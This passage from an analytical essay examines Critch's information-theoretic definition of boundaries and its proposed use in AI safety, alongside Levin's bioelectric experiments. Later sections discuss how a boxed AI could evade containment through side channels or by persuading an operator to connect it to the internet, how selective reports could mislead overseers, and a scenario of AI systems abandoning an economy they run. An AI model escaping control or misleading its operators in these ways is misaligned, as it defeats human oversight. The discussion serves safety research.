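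The experiment shows that an electrical change can make cells invasive without damage to their genes. It gives weaker support to the idea that cancer cells have become isolated, because these pigment cells changed in response to a signal from other cells. The all-or-none pattern doesn't require a joint decision. If the depolarised cells caused the release of a chemical such as serotonin, it could reach every pigment cell and affect each one the same way.

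Other tadpole experiments used human oncogenes, genes that can cause tumours. Levin reports that hyperpolarising cells could prevent the tumours these genes normally produce. In *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range* (2014), changing the voltage of cells far from those with the oncogene also reduced tumours. The proposed pathway involves butyrate, a small fatty acid made by bacteria, so the long-range effect may be partly chemical. The work does not show how far this effect would extend in a large animal or whether it would occur in mammals.

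The result that fits this account worst comes from Levin's own laboratory. *Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos* (Chernet, Fields and Levin, 2015) describes tadpoles given a mutated form of the oncogene KRAS, whose gap junctions were disrupted genetically. If isolation causes cancer, disrupting the junctions should have produced more tumours. It produced significantly fewer, whether the disruption was inside the tumours, in distant healthy tissue, or between the two. The reduction was greatest when the disruption was far from the cells with the oncogene.

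This supports Levin's view that tumours depend on communication across the body, but it contradicts the simple version of his prediction. A defender could say that the effect depends on what passes through the junctions, since they can carry signals that either promote or restrain growth. That is plausible, but then we can't tell whether a cell belongs to the larger self just from knowing that it is connected.

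*Cancer: A bioelectric disease?*, a more recent review, describes abnormal voltage as a result of cancer-causing signals and, in certain contexts, also a cause of malignant behaviour. In some systems, changing the voltage can partly separate that behaviour from the cell's genetic background. These claims would hold whether or not the cell's self has shrunk.

### Does blocking a junction move the edge of a self?

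Blocking gap junctions changes what cells build, but there are several reasons to doubt that it does so by moving the boundary of a self.

Gap junctions carry more than voltage. Emmons-Bell and colleagues themselves suggest that some other molecule crossing the junctions might explain their results. *smedinx 11 is a planarian stem cell gap junction* (2007) reports that reducing the activity of a single innexin gene in *S. mediterranea* stops regeneration altogether and prevents the worm from maintaining its stem cells. So blocking a junction may deprive a cell of something it needs to function, which is different from removing it from a group.

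The choice between head and tail is also easy to disturb in other ways. Drugs that act on serotonin, dopamine or acetylcholine can produce worms with two heads or none. Suppressing the gene *activin-2* can do this too, by removing a difference in gene activity that normally distinguishes the front wound from the back one. Pietak, Bischof and colleagues (2019) built a computer model that accounts for many of these outcomes, and tests of its predictions suggested that the nervous system is a source of instructions. A second head therefore shows that something disrupted this choice, but disrupted gap junctions are only one possible cause.

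The worms' cells also kept cooperating after their junctions were blocked, though they followed a different plan. In a two-headed worm, they build two complete heads, each with its own brain, and do it again after every cut. If uncoupled cells fall back on the goals of single cells, the growth should have been disorganised. Levin could point out that octanol only partly blocks the junctions and soon washes out, so most cells stayed coupled. In that case, the worms are evidence about how a coupled tissue stores a plan, but they can't show what happens to cells that become uncoupled.

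Emmons-Bell and colleagues also show how head shapes might form without goals. In their simulation, fixed cells release a substance that repels moving cells, and the moving cells push against an elastic outer boundary. To represent octanol, they silenced some of the fixed cells. The moving cells escaped through the resulting gaps and pushed the boundary outwards, and different gaps produced four different heads. The ratio of two lengths in each simulated head was fairly close to that of a real one, for example 1.79 against 1.92 for the rounded head. The match was worse for the cat-like head, at 5.0 against 7.4. The researchers chose the gaps and the stiffness of the boundary to get these shapes, so the simulation shows only that such a mechanism could produce them. It also represents only how the heads first form, and not their return to the usual shape weeks later, which looks most like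 the pursuit of a goal.

Levin would not regard a mechanical explanation as a rival to his own. He argues that we can't decide in advance whether words like "goal" apply literally to cells, and that we should judge a description by whether it leads to new experiments and improves prediction and control. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin (2022) turns this into a scale of what it takes to change a system's behaviour. You have to rebuild a clock's parts, but a thermostat only needs a new set point, an animal can be trained, and a person may respond to an argument.

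The flatworms provide some support for this approach. If a worm stores a target that can differ from its present shape, it makes sense to cut worms that look normal, and this revealed a change that other researchers would have missed. It also made sense to try resetting the target with a drug, without knowing how cells build a tail. Levin's 2022 paper compares the worms to deer, which can grow an extra antler branch at the site of a wound for years after the damaged antler has fallen off.

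But on Levin's own scale, rewriting a set point puts the worm's tissue at the same level as a thermostat. That may be enough for agency in the broad sense, although a thermostat would not count as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' test. The useful idea in these experiments was a stored target, and researchers can look for such a target without deciding where the self that holds it ends. Levin accepts something close to this, since he says his proposals about bioelectric networks can be explored without accepting his wider view that minds are everywhere.

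A more direct test would combine two of the experiments by rearranging a tadpole's face and then blocking the gap junctions between its parts, while leaving those within each part open. If the eyes and jaws still moved to their normal positions, the shared goal would not depend on those junctions. If each part stayed healthy but the face never returned to its normal arrangement, and a chemical substitute for the missing signals did not help, researchers would have better reason to think that the junctions had made the parts into one agent.

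## How can the crossing of a boundary be measured?

Ions that enter a cell through gap junctions bypass the part of its membrane that senses the surroundings. Critch (2022) proposed a way to measure such crossings in bits in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. He had AI safety in mind but meant his definition to cover cell membranes, fences and national borders too.

Critch writes about living systems instead of agents, because he thinks many living systems are not very agentic even if they have preferences. In his definition, a living system has four properties:

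- (a) It is part of the world.
- (b) It has a boundary that approximately separates its inside, which he calls its viscera, from everything else.
- (c) Some features of the boundary, the active ones, carry influence outwards, and others, the passive ones, carry it inwards.
- (d) The boundary and viscera together make decisions that keep all four properties in being.

Critch admits that property (d) is somewhat circular. He finds the combination interesting because systems that perpetuate themselves last longer, so the world contains more of them.

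### A world in four parts

Critch models the whole world as a Markov chain whose state includes every detail. The starting distribution and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next determine how likely each possible history is. He leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics, but doubts that accounting for either would make the concept useless.

He then splits the state of the world into four parts that together account for everything exactly once. For a bacterium they might be:

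| Part | In a bacterium | What its next state may depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Environment (E) | the surrounding fluid | E, P and A |
| Passive boundary (P) | receptors on the surface | E, P and A |
| Active boundary (A) | the tails it swims with | V, A and P |
| Viscera (V) | the chemistry inside | V, A and P |

Critch's four parts correspond to Friston's external, sensory, active and internal states, and follow the same rules about influence. Critch noticed the similarity to a textbook on active inference only after his second draft. Unlike Friston's original construction, Critch's does not require a steady state. He expects the rules to hold only approximately, and his two measures quantify how far a system departs from them.

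### Infiltration and exfiltration

Writing V′ for the viscera one step later, and likewise for the other parts, the measures for a single step are

infiltration = I((V′, A′); E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = I((P′, E′); V | A, P, E).

Infiltration is how much information the environment gives you about the system's next viscera and actions if you already know its present viscera and boundary. Exfiltration is how much information the viscera give you about the next environment and perceptions if you already know the present environment and boundary.

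Suppose the environment is a fair coin that somebody tosses again at every step, whatever state the system is in. Through some leak, the viscera match the coin one step later 90% of the time. Without seeing the coin, you have 1 bit of uncertainty about V′. Once you see it, the uncertainty falls to

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.469 bits.

Infiltration is the difference, 0.531 bits per step.

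If the leak is closed and the system instead has a sensor, P, that always equals E, the viscera respond to the sensor and still match the coin 90% of the time. The coin affects the inside as much as before, but infiltration is zero because anyone who knows P already knows E.

Infiltration therefore measures only the influence that bypasses the sensors. A virus in the air can infiltrate a person, according to *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, but a persuasive lie doesn't add to the measure because it enters through the ears. One reader of that post objected that blocking the influence that bypasses the senses doesn't help much if an attacker can still take control of a person through them.

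Exfiltration works the same way in the other direction. If a card player privately chooses between two equally likely moves and a brain scanner predicts her choice correctly 90% of the time, exfiltration is 0.531 bits. If she announces her choice and the scanner's prediction depends only on the announcement, exfiltration is zero.

Both measures compare one step with the next, so they allow for memory. For example, the squirrel's memory of where its acorn is follows from its memory one step earlier, so the acorn's position adds no information about it and infiltration is zero.

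Critch says that a perfect information boundary separates inside from outside when infiltration and exfiltration are both zero. The two lamps that always flash together are a counterexample, because both measures are zero although the lamps are perfectly correlated. The "leftover" term that Rosas and colleagues use detects this correlation.

Critch leaves open how to combine the steps into one number, suggesting an average, an average that discounts later steps, or the maximum. The choice matters for rare events. If the coin leaks in only one step out of a thousand, average infiltration is about 0.0005 bits, while the maximum is 0.531 bits. Neither figure measures the damage the leak does. A coin toss that decides whether a needle pierces a cell carries at most 1 bit, and so does one that decides whether a harmless dye gets in.

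### Decision rules

Critch defines a decision rule as any function that takes the present V, A and P and gives probabilities for V′ and A′. The environment is not an input, so describing a system by such a rule assumes that the environment affects the system's choices only through the passive boundary.

He also needs a measure of how badly a rule describes what the system does. One of his suggestions is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the rule's. In the leaking-coin example, the best available rule gives heads and tails equal probability, because it cannot use the coin. The true probabilities are 90% and 10%, so the error is

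0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.531 bits.

This equals the infiltration. In general, with this measure of error, infiltration is the smallest average error any decision rule can achieve in that step. A rule can therefore describe a system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. Critch derives this condition for any measure of error that is zero exactly when the rule is right.

The error measures how well the rule predicts the system, not how well the system chooses. For example, "fly towards the light" might describe a moth almost perfectly until the moth reaches a candle flame. A rule stays accurate over a long period only if infiltration stays low and the system's own choices don't destroy the conditions under which the rule works. Critch uses this to give property (d) a precise meaning. He also defines a "situation rule", which predicts the environment and the passive boundary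 without using information about the viscera. If this rule also stays accurate, the environment remains hospitable, and he suggests treating this as a definition of having a niche.

The formal test is easier to pass than the word "decision" suggests, because Critch's definition allows any function to count as a decision rule. A rule that describes how a rock warms and cools through its surface could stay accurate for a million years. Critch would presumably not call a rock alive, so his definition needs something more to exclude rocks.

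### Crossings that a system admits

Living systems sometimes open their boundaries on purpose. Critch imagines two paramecia (single-celled organisms), Alex and Bailey, that exchange DNA. Alex opens its boundary, following its decision rule, and leaves Bailey free to decide by its own rule whether to open too. If Bailey opens, DNA crosses its boundary, but Critch does not count this as a violation because the crossing followed Bailey's own rule.

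The number of bits doesn't distinguish an exchange from an attack. Suppose either of two versions of a gene is equally likely to enter Bailey, and nothing on its boundary indicates which. Infiltration is 1 bit whether Bailey receives the gene in an exchange or a virus injects it. To tell the two cases apart, an observer has to know Bailey's rule and check whether it led Bailey to open.

The exchange also makes the rule less accurate. The rule may predict that Bailey opens, but it cannot predict which version of the gene comes in, so a system that ever admits anything in this way has no perfect rule. Critch requires only a good fit, which allows brief openings if the rule works again afterwards.

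A system's rule can also admit something harmful. A reed warbler will often hatch a cuckoo's egg laid in its nest and feed the chick, although the chick pushes the warbler's own eggs out. The bird's rule admits the cuckoo, so by Critch's distinction the cuckoo might not violate any boundary. Consent in this sense requires only that the rule operated, and a deceiver can make it operate by giving the system the right perceptions.

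### Critch's quarrel with free energy

Although Critch's four parts match Friston's, he thinks it is a crucial mistake to describe a living system as minimising free energy. He gives three reasons:

1. Many organisms are better described as satisficers, which settle for a good enough result, than as optimisers.
2. Assuming that organisms minimise energy overlooks bargains by which they could save energy together and spend it on other goals.
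3. Organisms probably exist because they tend to keep themselves functioning as decision-makers, and not because they minimise surprise to their models of the world.

The first objection is a fair one against a theory of how animals choose, but it is weaker against the free energy principle. The principle can describe a bead on a spring as lowering its surprise, though nobody thinks the bead is looking for the best option. The second objection, at least as Critch words it, seems to treat free energy as the kind of energy an organism uses up. Variational free energy is not physical energy, so an organism could lower it while consuming a lot of food.

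The third is the most substantial, because the two theories can give different results for the same animal. In Friston's theory, hunger is a goal for the animal that is usually hungry, whereas Critch's only criterion is whether the animal's way of making decisions survives. But Critch's theory also has difficult cases, such as the Pacific salmon, which swims upstream, spawns and dies, so that its own decisions end its decision-making. Critch could reply that the lineage perpetuates itself, but then the boundary is no longer the salmon's skin.

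### Can the bits show which way the influence went?

Infiltration is closely related to transfer entropy, a common measure of how much the past of one process helps predict the next step of another. Statisticians and physicists have found several ways such measures can mislead.

Infiltration understates a leak when the sensor also carries information about the environment. Suppose P always equals the coin, but the system ignores P and the viscera still copy the coin through the leak. Infiltration is then zero, because an observer who knows P already knows E. If the ignored sensor is right only 80% of the time, infiltration is about 0.36 bits, although the same leak gave 0.531 bits earlier. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, describe the general case, in which one cause is a copy of another and conditional mutual information is zero however strong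 the direct influence is.

One proposal is to cut the causal arrow in question and measure how far the overall probabilities change. In the coin example, this means disconnecting the leak and feeding the viscera an unrelated coin toss. The result is 0.531 bits if the viscera ignore the sensor or there is no sensor, and zero if all the influence goes through the sensor. This is the better answer, but it requires knowing what the viscera would do if the sensor and the coin differed. Nobody could learn this by observation alone, because the two never differ.

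Another problem is that some influence comes from two sources jointly. Suppose the viscera hold one random bit, which flips if the coin lands heads and stays the same if it lands tails. Infiltration is 1 bit, as it would be if the viscera copied the coin. But someone who controls the coin and can't see inside could choose the bit's new value only in the copying case. *Information Flows?*, by James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), uses the flipping case to argue that transfer entropy wrongly attributes to one process information that comes from both together. *Modes of Information Flow* (2018) calls the influence synergistic in the flipping case and intrinsic in the copying case, and points out that transfer entropy cannot distinguish them, which is a serious limitation for anyone worried about manipulation.

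The measure can also fail to distinguish small leaks from large ones. In *The problem of infinite information flow*, Bian and Bollt (2025) prove that for a wide class of deterministic systems with continuous variables, conditional mutual information is either zero or infinite. For example, if V′ is exactly V plus a thousandth of E, anyone who knows V and V′ can calculate E to unlimited precision, so infiltration is infinite even though E affects V′ only slightly.

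Adding noise makes infiltration finite, but its value then depends on the amount of noise. Suppose V′ is V plus a tenth of E plus Gaussian noise, where E is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. If the noise has the same standard deviation as E, infiltration is about 0.007 bits. If the noise's standard deviation is a thousand times smaller, infiltration is about 6.6 bits, although E affects the viscera just as strongly. Bian and Bollt suggest dividing the variables into discrete cells and comparing systems by a related quantity. Critch's world state contains every detail, so he would need a step like this before applying his measures to continuous physics.

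### Storms that never come

Critch's measures depend on the probabilities of the world's histories, so they can fail to reflect how well a boundary would withstand events that those histories don't contain. For example, in a valley where the wind never blows, a tent and a bunker both have zero infiltration, because an environment that never varies carries no information.

Rare events have a similar effect. If the coin in the leaking example lands heads only 1% of the time, infiltration falls from 0.531 to about 0.025 bits, although the leak is unchanged. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the influence a cause actually has from the influence it could have. They measure the latter by channel capacity, the most information the connection could carry if somebody chose the inputs. The leak's capacity is 0.531 bits however often the coin lands heads. Janzing and colleagues prefer to measure actual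 influence, partly because there is little data on rare inputs. But an attacker would choose the inputs that do the most damage, so capacity seems more relevant to whether a boundary is secure.

The measure can miss regular events entirely. Suppose a lamp switches on and off at alternate steps and its light leaks into a cell, whose chemistry copies the lamp's state one step later. The cell's state is then always the opposite of the lamp's, so anyone who knows the cell's state also knows whether the lamp is on. Infiltration is therefore zero, although holding the lamp on would change the cell's chemistry.

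In *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, Lizier and Prokopenko (2008) compared transfer entropy with a measure based on intervention, which is how much a cell would change if somebody set its neighbour's state. They used a cellular automaton, a row of on/off cells that update according to their own state and those of their two neighbours. From each cell to its neighbour on the right, transfer entropy averaged 0.080 bits per step, or 0.193 after allowing for the receiving cell's other neighbour. The interventional measure was 0.523 bits. In the regularly repeating background, transfer entropy nearly vanished, while the effect of interventions was about as strong as in the patterns that moved across it. Lizier and Prokopenko consider both results correct, because transfer entropy measures prediction and the interventional measure measures causal effect.

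Critch could answer that his probabilities describe the real world in full detail, so they already weight every storm by its probability. But nobody knows those probabilities, and in a simulation somebody has to choose them. If a simulated world contains only one glider, many arbitrary boundaries could have almost no leaks. Adding things that collide with the glider would rule out many of these boundaries, but someone has to decide what to add.

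For this reason, some researchers would define boundaries through interventions, in the style of Kenton and colleagues, who make a similar complaint about defining agents by how much a goal helps to compress a description of their behaviour. That definition covers only what a system does, so a rock that happens to fit a pipe could count as an agent. An intervention test for boundaries would change the environment while holding the sensors fixed, and check whether the inside changed. This would expose the lamp and the ignored sensor. Researchers would still have to choose which interventions to use, since a strong enough one can break any boundary.

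### How long is a step?

The length of a time step can determine whether an influence counts as a crossing, though Critch doesn't consider a parameter for it crucial and mentions that one could be added later. Suppose a light turns red or green at random every second. The eye registers the colour half a second later, and the brain responds half a second after that, matching the colour 90% of the time. With steps of half a second, the brain's next state depends only on the eye's present one, so infiltration is zero. With steps of one second, the signal passes through the eye between two recorded moments. The eye's recorded state is then always out of date, so infiltration is 0.531 bits and ordinary seeing appears to be a crossing.

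Scott Garrabrant has a more basic objection to building boundaries on physical time. In *Boundaries vs Frames* he suggests that time and independence are nearly the same concept, so a better theory of one would probably change the other. He accepts that using a simple notion of time is better than saying nothing. One case that concerns him is an organism whose environment predicts it. Suppose a computer holds an exact, continuously updated copy of someone's brain. The environment then already contains everything in the viscera, so exfiltration is zero. The measure would register the scan that produced the copy, but not the continuing loss of privacy.

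### Who supplies the split?

Critch's formulas measure the leaks in a given division of the world. Looking for the division with the smallest leaks would not find living systems, because counting the whole world as viscera leaves nothing outside and makes both measures zero. As one reader pointed out in the discussion of *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets*, the parts needn't be fixed regions of space, so a boundary can follow an animal that moves. But somebody still has to choose which features the boundary follows.

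Dividing the boundary into active and passive parts is also difficult. Garrabrant doubted that every feature belongs naturally to one or the other. Skin temperature, for instance, depends on both blood flow and the weather. He suggested letting the two parts overlap, so that the active part carries all influence from the viscera and the passive part carries all influence from the environment. Critch replied that the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, could show whether the viscera or the environment controls each feature more. This would assign every feature to a part, but Garrabrant still found it too approximate.

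Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, also treats separation as a matter of degree. He assigns each point in space a number between 0 and 1 that measures how independent the inside and outside are, given a local blanket. The number indicates how strongly that point insulates one from the other, and it too depends on what counts as inside.

Zarncke (2025), in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, tried to find the boundary between agent and environment from unlabelled data. His program groups variables that share a lot of information, then tests whether each group has a Markov blanket, allowing a small leak. If the test fails, it tries again with fewer groups. He ran it on simulated agents that follow simple rules in a shared environment. When agents interacted or shared resources, the program soon merged them into one. It also treats separate devices that behave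 identically, such as solar panels responding to the sun, as a single agent. Zarncke warns that an unmeasured common cause could put the boundaries in the wrong place, and says that the method can't yet find agents in real-world data.

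## Could an AI system be made safe by having it respect boundaries?

Critch wanted to measure boundary crossings so that researchers could eventually tell an AI system which ones to avoid. Under this proposal, AI systems would protect the boundaries of people, institutions and infrastructure instead of working out what people prefer and providing it. An AI system that ran a city's water supply would need to avoid poisoning the residents, entering their homes or taking over the hospital's computers, but it would not need a theory of what makes their lives go well. Lakin suggests that the same approach might extend to physical property rights.

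### Boundaries or preferences?

In *«Boundaries», Part 3b* (2022), Critch argues that boundaries are more basic than preferences because observers can agree on them more easily. Observers have to infer preferences from behaviour, but they can check a boundary, which is a pattern of information flow, by counting bits. Preferences also change, so an AI system that had to satisfy them might do so by changing them. People can use Bayes's rule to revise their beliefs on new evidence, but Critch sees no obvious source for a similar rule about preferences, other than people's existing preferences.

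Counting bits depends on judgment, since somebody first has to divide the world into parts and estimate the probabilities. Even so, the boundaries of bodies are easier to agree on than preferences. Two doctors who disagree about what a patient wants will usually agree about where her skin is. This advantage is smaller for minds, firms and nations.

Critch's other argument, in *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022), comes from bargaining. Game theorists describe what people want with utility functions, which have no natural zero. When people deal with each other repeatedly, a huge range of outcomes can be stable, and utilities alone don't single one out. Theories of bargaining narrow the range by comparing each possible deal with what the two sides would get if the talks failed. In John Nash's solution, the sides choose the deal that maximises

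(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where u is what each side gets from the deal and d is what it falls back on without one.

Suppose two neighbours can earn $100 from a joint job, and neither earns anything if they fail to agree. Nash's solution gives them $50 each. If one threatens to do $40 of damage to the other's shed if the talks fail, the victim's fallback drops to −$40, and the solution gives $70 to the neighbour who made the threat. Nash recognised in 1953 that events during a negotiation can change the fallback. Critch's answer is that a protected boundary keeps the fallback fixed. If both sheds are protected, the split returns to $50 each.

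Critch would find the fallback by looking first for a strong physical barrier, then for a social convention that protects it, and then for a convention that both sides would have accepted before knowing which side they would be on.

This explains well why people value a home they can walk away to. But the fallback also carries existing inequality into the deal. If one neighbour could earn $40 alone in a well-equipped shed, protecting everyone's shed would give that neighbour $70. And a convention protects the weaker side only if the stronger side has a reason to keep it. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch speculates that such conventions tend to emerge among living systems, and suspects that someone could prove a theorem about this. His example of a powerful institution that respects people's autonomy is science, which follows the Belmont Report in its treatment of experimental subjects in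 the United States. But scientists are people too, and other people can punish them for breaking those rules.

### Eight problems

Critch lists eight problems in AI safety that a theory of boundaries might help with:

- Containment: confining an AI system so that it affects the world only through chosen output channels.
- Corrigibility: building a system that cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down.
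- Mild optimisation: building a system that doesn't pursue its goal further than it needs to.
- Impact regularisation: defining "change to the environment" so that designers can penalise harmful side effects.
- Counterfactuals: defining what would have happened if the system had chosen differently.
- Mesa-optimisers: trained systems that pursue goals of their own, which may not be the ones their trainers intended.
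- Preference plasticity: deciding what it means to serve people whose preferences change.
- Unscoped consequentialism: judging actions only by their results, which can give a system reason to resist correction and confinement.

Most of his suggestions are brief. For instance, when two copies of a program must each choose whether to cooperate or defect, he would draw one boundary around both, so that each copy counts as controlling both choices. Containment, corrigibility and side effects show more clearly what a boundary would add to an AI system's instructions.

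For containment, the boundary goes around the AI system. Its output channel is the active part, and the designers require exfiltration, the influence that leaves by any other route, to stay near zero. If the only permitted output were text on a screen, but someone outside could read part of the system's memory from the computer's power consumption, exfiltration would rise and the box would fail the test. Critch's main advice is to define the box by information flow rather than preferences. He is answering people who think a well-aligned system would need no box, since it would stay inside if we preferred it to. A test for leaks doesn't depend on whether the system understands or shares that preference.

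The test does not account for the content of messages. A message that persuades an operator to connect the machine to the internet leaves through the permitted channel, so it does not count as exfiltration. Designers could narrow the channel by limiting each output to one of 1,000 fixed answers, which carries at most about 10 bits, but a single bit is enough to approve a dangerous drug. Designers also need to know which processes and copies of the system belong inside the box.

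Corrigibility requires an AI system to keep its own boundary open to people while respecting theirs. Critch says that the system must let people reach into its processing to stop an action, rewrite code or shut it down, and must not interfere too much with their thinking about whether to do so. In a formal specification, the first requirement might be that a shutdown command determines the system's next state, whatever the system was computing before. The second would limit infiltration across the operator's boundary.

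The first requirement is fairly precise, though the designers must also decide whose commands the system should accept, or a thief could use the same opening. The second is much harder to state. An operator can't judge the system without information from it, so the system has to influence the operator's thinking. A selective report that makes a fault look harmless enters through the operator's eyes, so infiltration stays at zero. Critch's phrase "too much" is meant to exclude such reports, but the measure doesn't specify how much is too much. A rule of respecting boundaries also doesn't explain why the operator's boundary should stay closed while the machine's opens, so the designers have to decide that separately.

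Boundaries help separate side effects that matter from those that don't. Suppose an office robot moves 200 shared chairs to clean the floor and opens one private drawer. A penalty on all changes would count 201, nearly all harmless, while a penalty on boundary crossings would count only the drawer. Critch applies the same idea to knowing when to stop. "Enough" often means enough to keep some living system going, such as enough food for a person, and "too much" often means violating the boundary of another living system.

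Critch compares a safe AI system to an electrician, who may come into your home to fix a thermostat but may not use the thermostat to send emails from your account. The job has both a goal and a scope, which limits how the electrician may pursue the goal and even what they should think about. Critch believes it would be a mistake to combine the two in one objective function, though he doesn't fully explain why. A small example supports his view. Suppose one plan is worth 10 and crosses a boundary by 1 bit, while another is worth 4 and crosses none. If the designers subtract 5 for each bit, the first plan still scores higher, 5 to 4. A scope would rule out the first plan however much it was worth.

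A strict limit is also difficult because everyone's boundary already leaks. People breathe in viruses and other people's smoke whatever the AI system does. The designers could instead limit the extra infiltration that a plan causes, but they would again face the problem of counterfactuals, because they would need to know what would have crossed the boundary without the plan.

### A specification made of prohibitions

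Dalrymple has the most detailed plan for using boundaries. In his Open Agency Architecture, which he proposed in December 2022, people don't have to trust a powerful AI system directly. The plan has roughly four steps:

1. People and AI systems build a formal model of the relevant part of the world.
2. Language models help people to express their requirements in the model's formal language. Most of these are prohibitions.
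3. A powerful AI system, kept in a box, proposes a plan for a limited task over a limited time.
4. Only plans that verifiably meet the requirements leave the box.

Boundaries belong in the second step. Dalrymple's "deontic sufficiency hypothesis", which *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes, says that people could understand and write down a set of features of possible futures such that keeping them all near zero is feasible and would make an existential catastrophe very unlikely. He thinks violations of boundaries are good candidates for these features. For a plan to run a chemical plant for a year, the features might include the amount of each toxin that enters each resident's body.

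Dalrymple intends respect for boundaries to be a less ambitious goal than teaching a machine human values. He expects it to help prevent deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because cancer develops inside a person's boundary. This makes sense if only whole people have protected boundaries. In Levin's account, though, a tumour consists of cells whose selves have shrunk, so anyone writing a specification that protected boundaries at every scale would have to explain why it excluded a tumour's boundary.

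In the dialogue with Lakin, Dalrymple says that he wants to formalise rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. The last rule is relevant to Lakin's worry that a person no longer looks sovereign to an AI system that can simulate their brain. Dalrymple suggests using boundaries to find the humans in the model and then treating them as players in a cooperative game, even if the system could predict their every move. The specification would then protect people because they are human, not because they are unpredictable. He adds that he hasn't thought much about this.

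Checking a plan against a model protects people only from harms the model includes. If the model of the chemical plant leaves out groundwater, a plan that poisons the wells will pass the check. Critch's definition also uses a single clock for the whole world, which Dalrymple considers clearly inadequate. He would prefer to record only which events can affect which others.

### The workshops and the ARIA programme

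The Austin workshop in February 2024 was meant to explore what people might want from boundaries. Lakin reported in January that Dalrymple had asked for a second workshop, which met in Berkeley in April to work on the mathematics. Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024), written by a participant, describes how far those at Berkeley were from a shared definition. After Nathaniel Virgo gave a talk on control theory, a small group listed his key words and symbols and found that each of them was translating these into a different kind of mathematics. They had to settle what "system" meant before they could argue about "boundary" and "boundary violation", as they had hoped to do.

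The group proposed definitions from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how structures relate and combine. An interface is a type that specifies how a system can connect to others. A system is an object with a given interface. An interaction is a rule for connecting several interfaces, and applying it to systems with those interfaces gives a larger system. These definitions make it easy to describe how systems combine, but the group had not yet defined time, a system's set of possible states, or a part of a system, all of which Critch's definition of a boundary uses. Topos Institute concluded that the organisers of any later workshop should settle the basic vocabulary beforehand.

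Another suggestion from Berkeley was to use different words for two things that people call boundaries. A "membrane" would separate an agent's body from its surroundings, and a "viability regime" would be the range of conditions in which the agent does well. This would help with the bacterium that starves behind an intact membrane, because starvation takes it out of its viability regime. But protecting viability regimes requires knowing what each agent needs, and boundaries were originally attractive partly because they avoided this requirement.

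Lakin had also received $40,000 in the hope of starting new projects. According to Lakin, the money paid for the Berkeley workshop, and the remaining $10,000 or so funded three small grants, including one for work on definitions of autonomy and boundaries.

Dalrymple's wider plan received far more support and became the basis of Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Lakin put its budget at more than $74 million over four years. One part, Technical Area 1, would build mathematical tools for describing systems and checking their safety. Technical Area 2 would develop AI systems to use those tools. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (June 2025) listed £18 million for the second phase of Technical Area 2.

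Five months later the programme changed direction. ARIA explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier AI had advanced so quickly that it made more sense to expand the tools than to pay for specialised AI systems to use them. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists Technical Area 2 as cancelled. In 2026 Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and ARIA now plans to demonstrate the tools in cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, the new programme director, wrote the revised programme thesis. Her *Safeguarded AI* says the original thesis aimed to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical work.

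Somebody could still use the tools to write a rule about human boundaries, but the programme no longer plans to build the AI systems whose plans would have to obey it. Cybersecurity may be an easier place to start, because an engineer can list which processes should have access to which parts of a computer's memory, and nobody has a comparable list for a human mind. For the same reason, success in cybersecurity would be only indirect evidence that a specification could protect people.

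### Harm without a crossing

Manipulation is the most serious difficulty for the proposal. The most natural way for an AI system to harm someone's judgement is to talk to them, and this would not count as infiltration, because the definition excludes anything that enters through the senses.

Critch offers the beginning of an answer in his discussion of mesa-optimisers. People make decisions using a simplified model of the world, which works if

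prediction from the summary ≈ summary of what actually happens next.

He regards actions that destroy this match as a kind of boundary violation, because people then can't choose actions for the effects they want. For example, you might believe that if you hear your daughter ask for money on the phone, she needs it. An AI system that imitates her voice makes this belief unreliable, so the imitation counts as a violation even though it reached you through your ears.

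This covers some deception, but it is both too broad and too narrow. New technology and surprise parties also make people's models less accurate. Flattery and an endless supply of true but one-sided news might not, if people's predictions about daily life still come out right. Critch does not say how large a mismatch has to be, or whose model to use when people's models differ.

Slow harm from air pollution is a different case, because the pollution enters the body without passing through the senses. But infiltration misses anything that never varies, so constant smog scores zero even if it damages people's lungs. Measuring the amount of a toxin instead would avoid this, but someone would then have to set a safe dose. A commenter on Dalrymple's dialogue asks whether carbon dioxide from someone's breath or a little alcohol in food violates other people's boundaries, and finds no single rule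 that covers such cases. Lakin proposed, and Dalrymple agreed, that clean air and clean water would need their own entries in the specification, along with a manageably small number of other requirements.

Harm through markets is harder to add to such a list. If an AI system bought most of the world's grain at the market price, people who couldn't afford bread would starve. Yet the system would have crossed no one's boundaries, because every seller would have consented and nothing harmful would have entered anyone's body. The designers could require a supply of affordable food, but they would have to foresee this and every similar case.

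One critic makes the same point about neglect in a comment on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*. In the critic's example, AI systems automate the whole economy, wait until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stop maintaining it. Everyone dies, even though the AI systems have crossed no boundary. The compiler replied that if the AI systems had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft, because people had planned their lives around it. This seems right about promises, but it extends the boundary from a person's body and mind to what that person has been led to expect, and neither infiltration nor exfiltration measures those expectations. It also gives no protection if nobody thought to ask for a promise.

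Dalrymple can accept that respecting boundaries won't cure cancer, since he aims to prevent catastrophe and leave other good things to other methods. He can't give the same answer about the abandoned economy, because that is a catastrophe. To prevent it, his specification would need a positive duty to keep essential systems running, or a limit on how dependent people may become.

### Crossings that help

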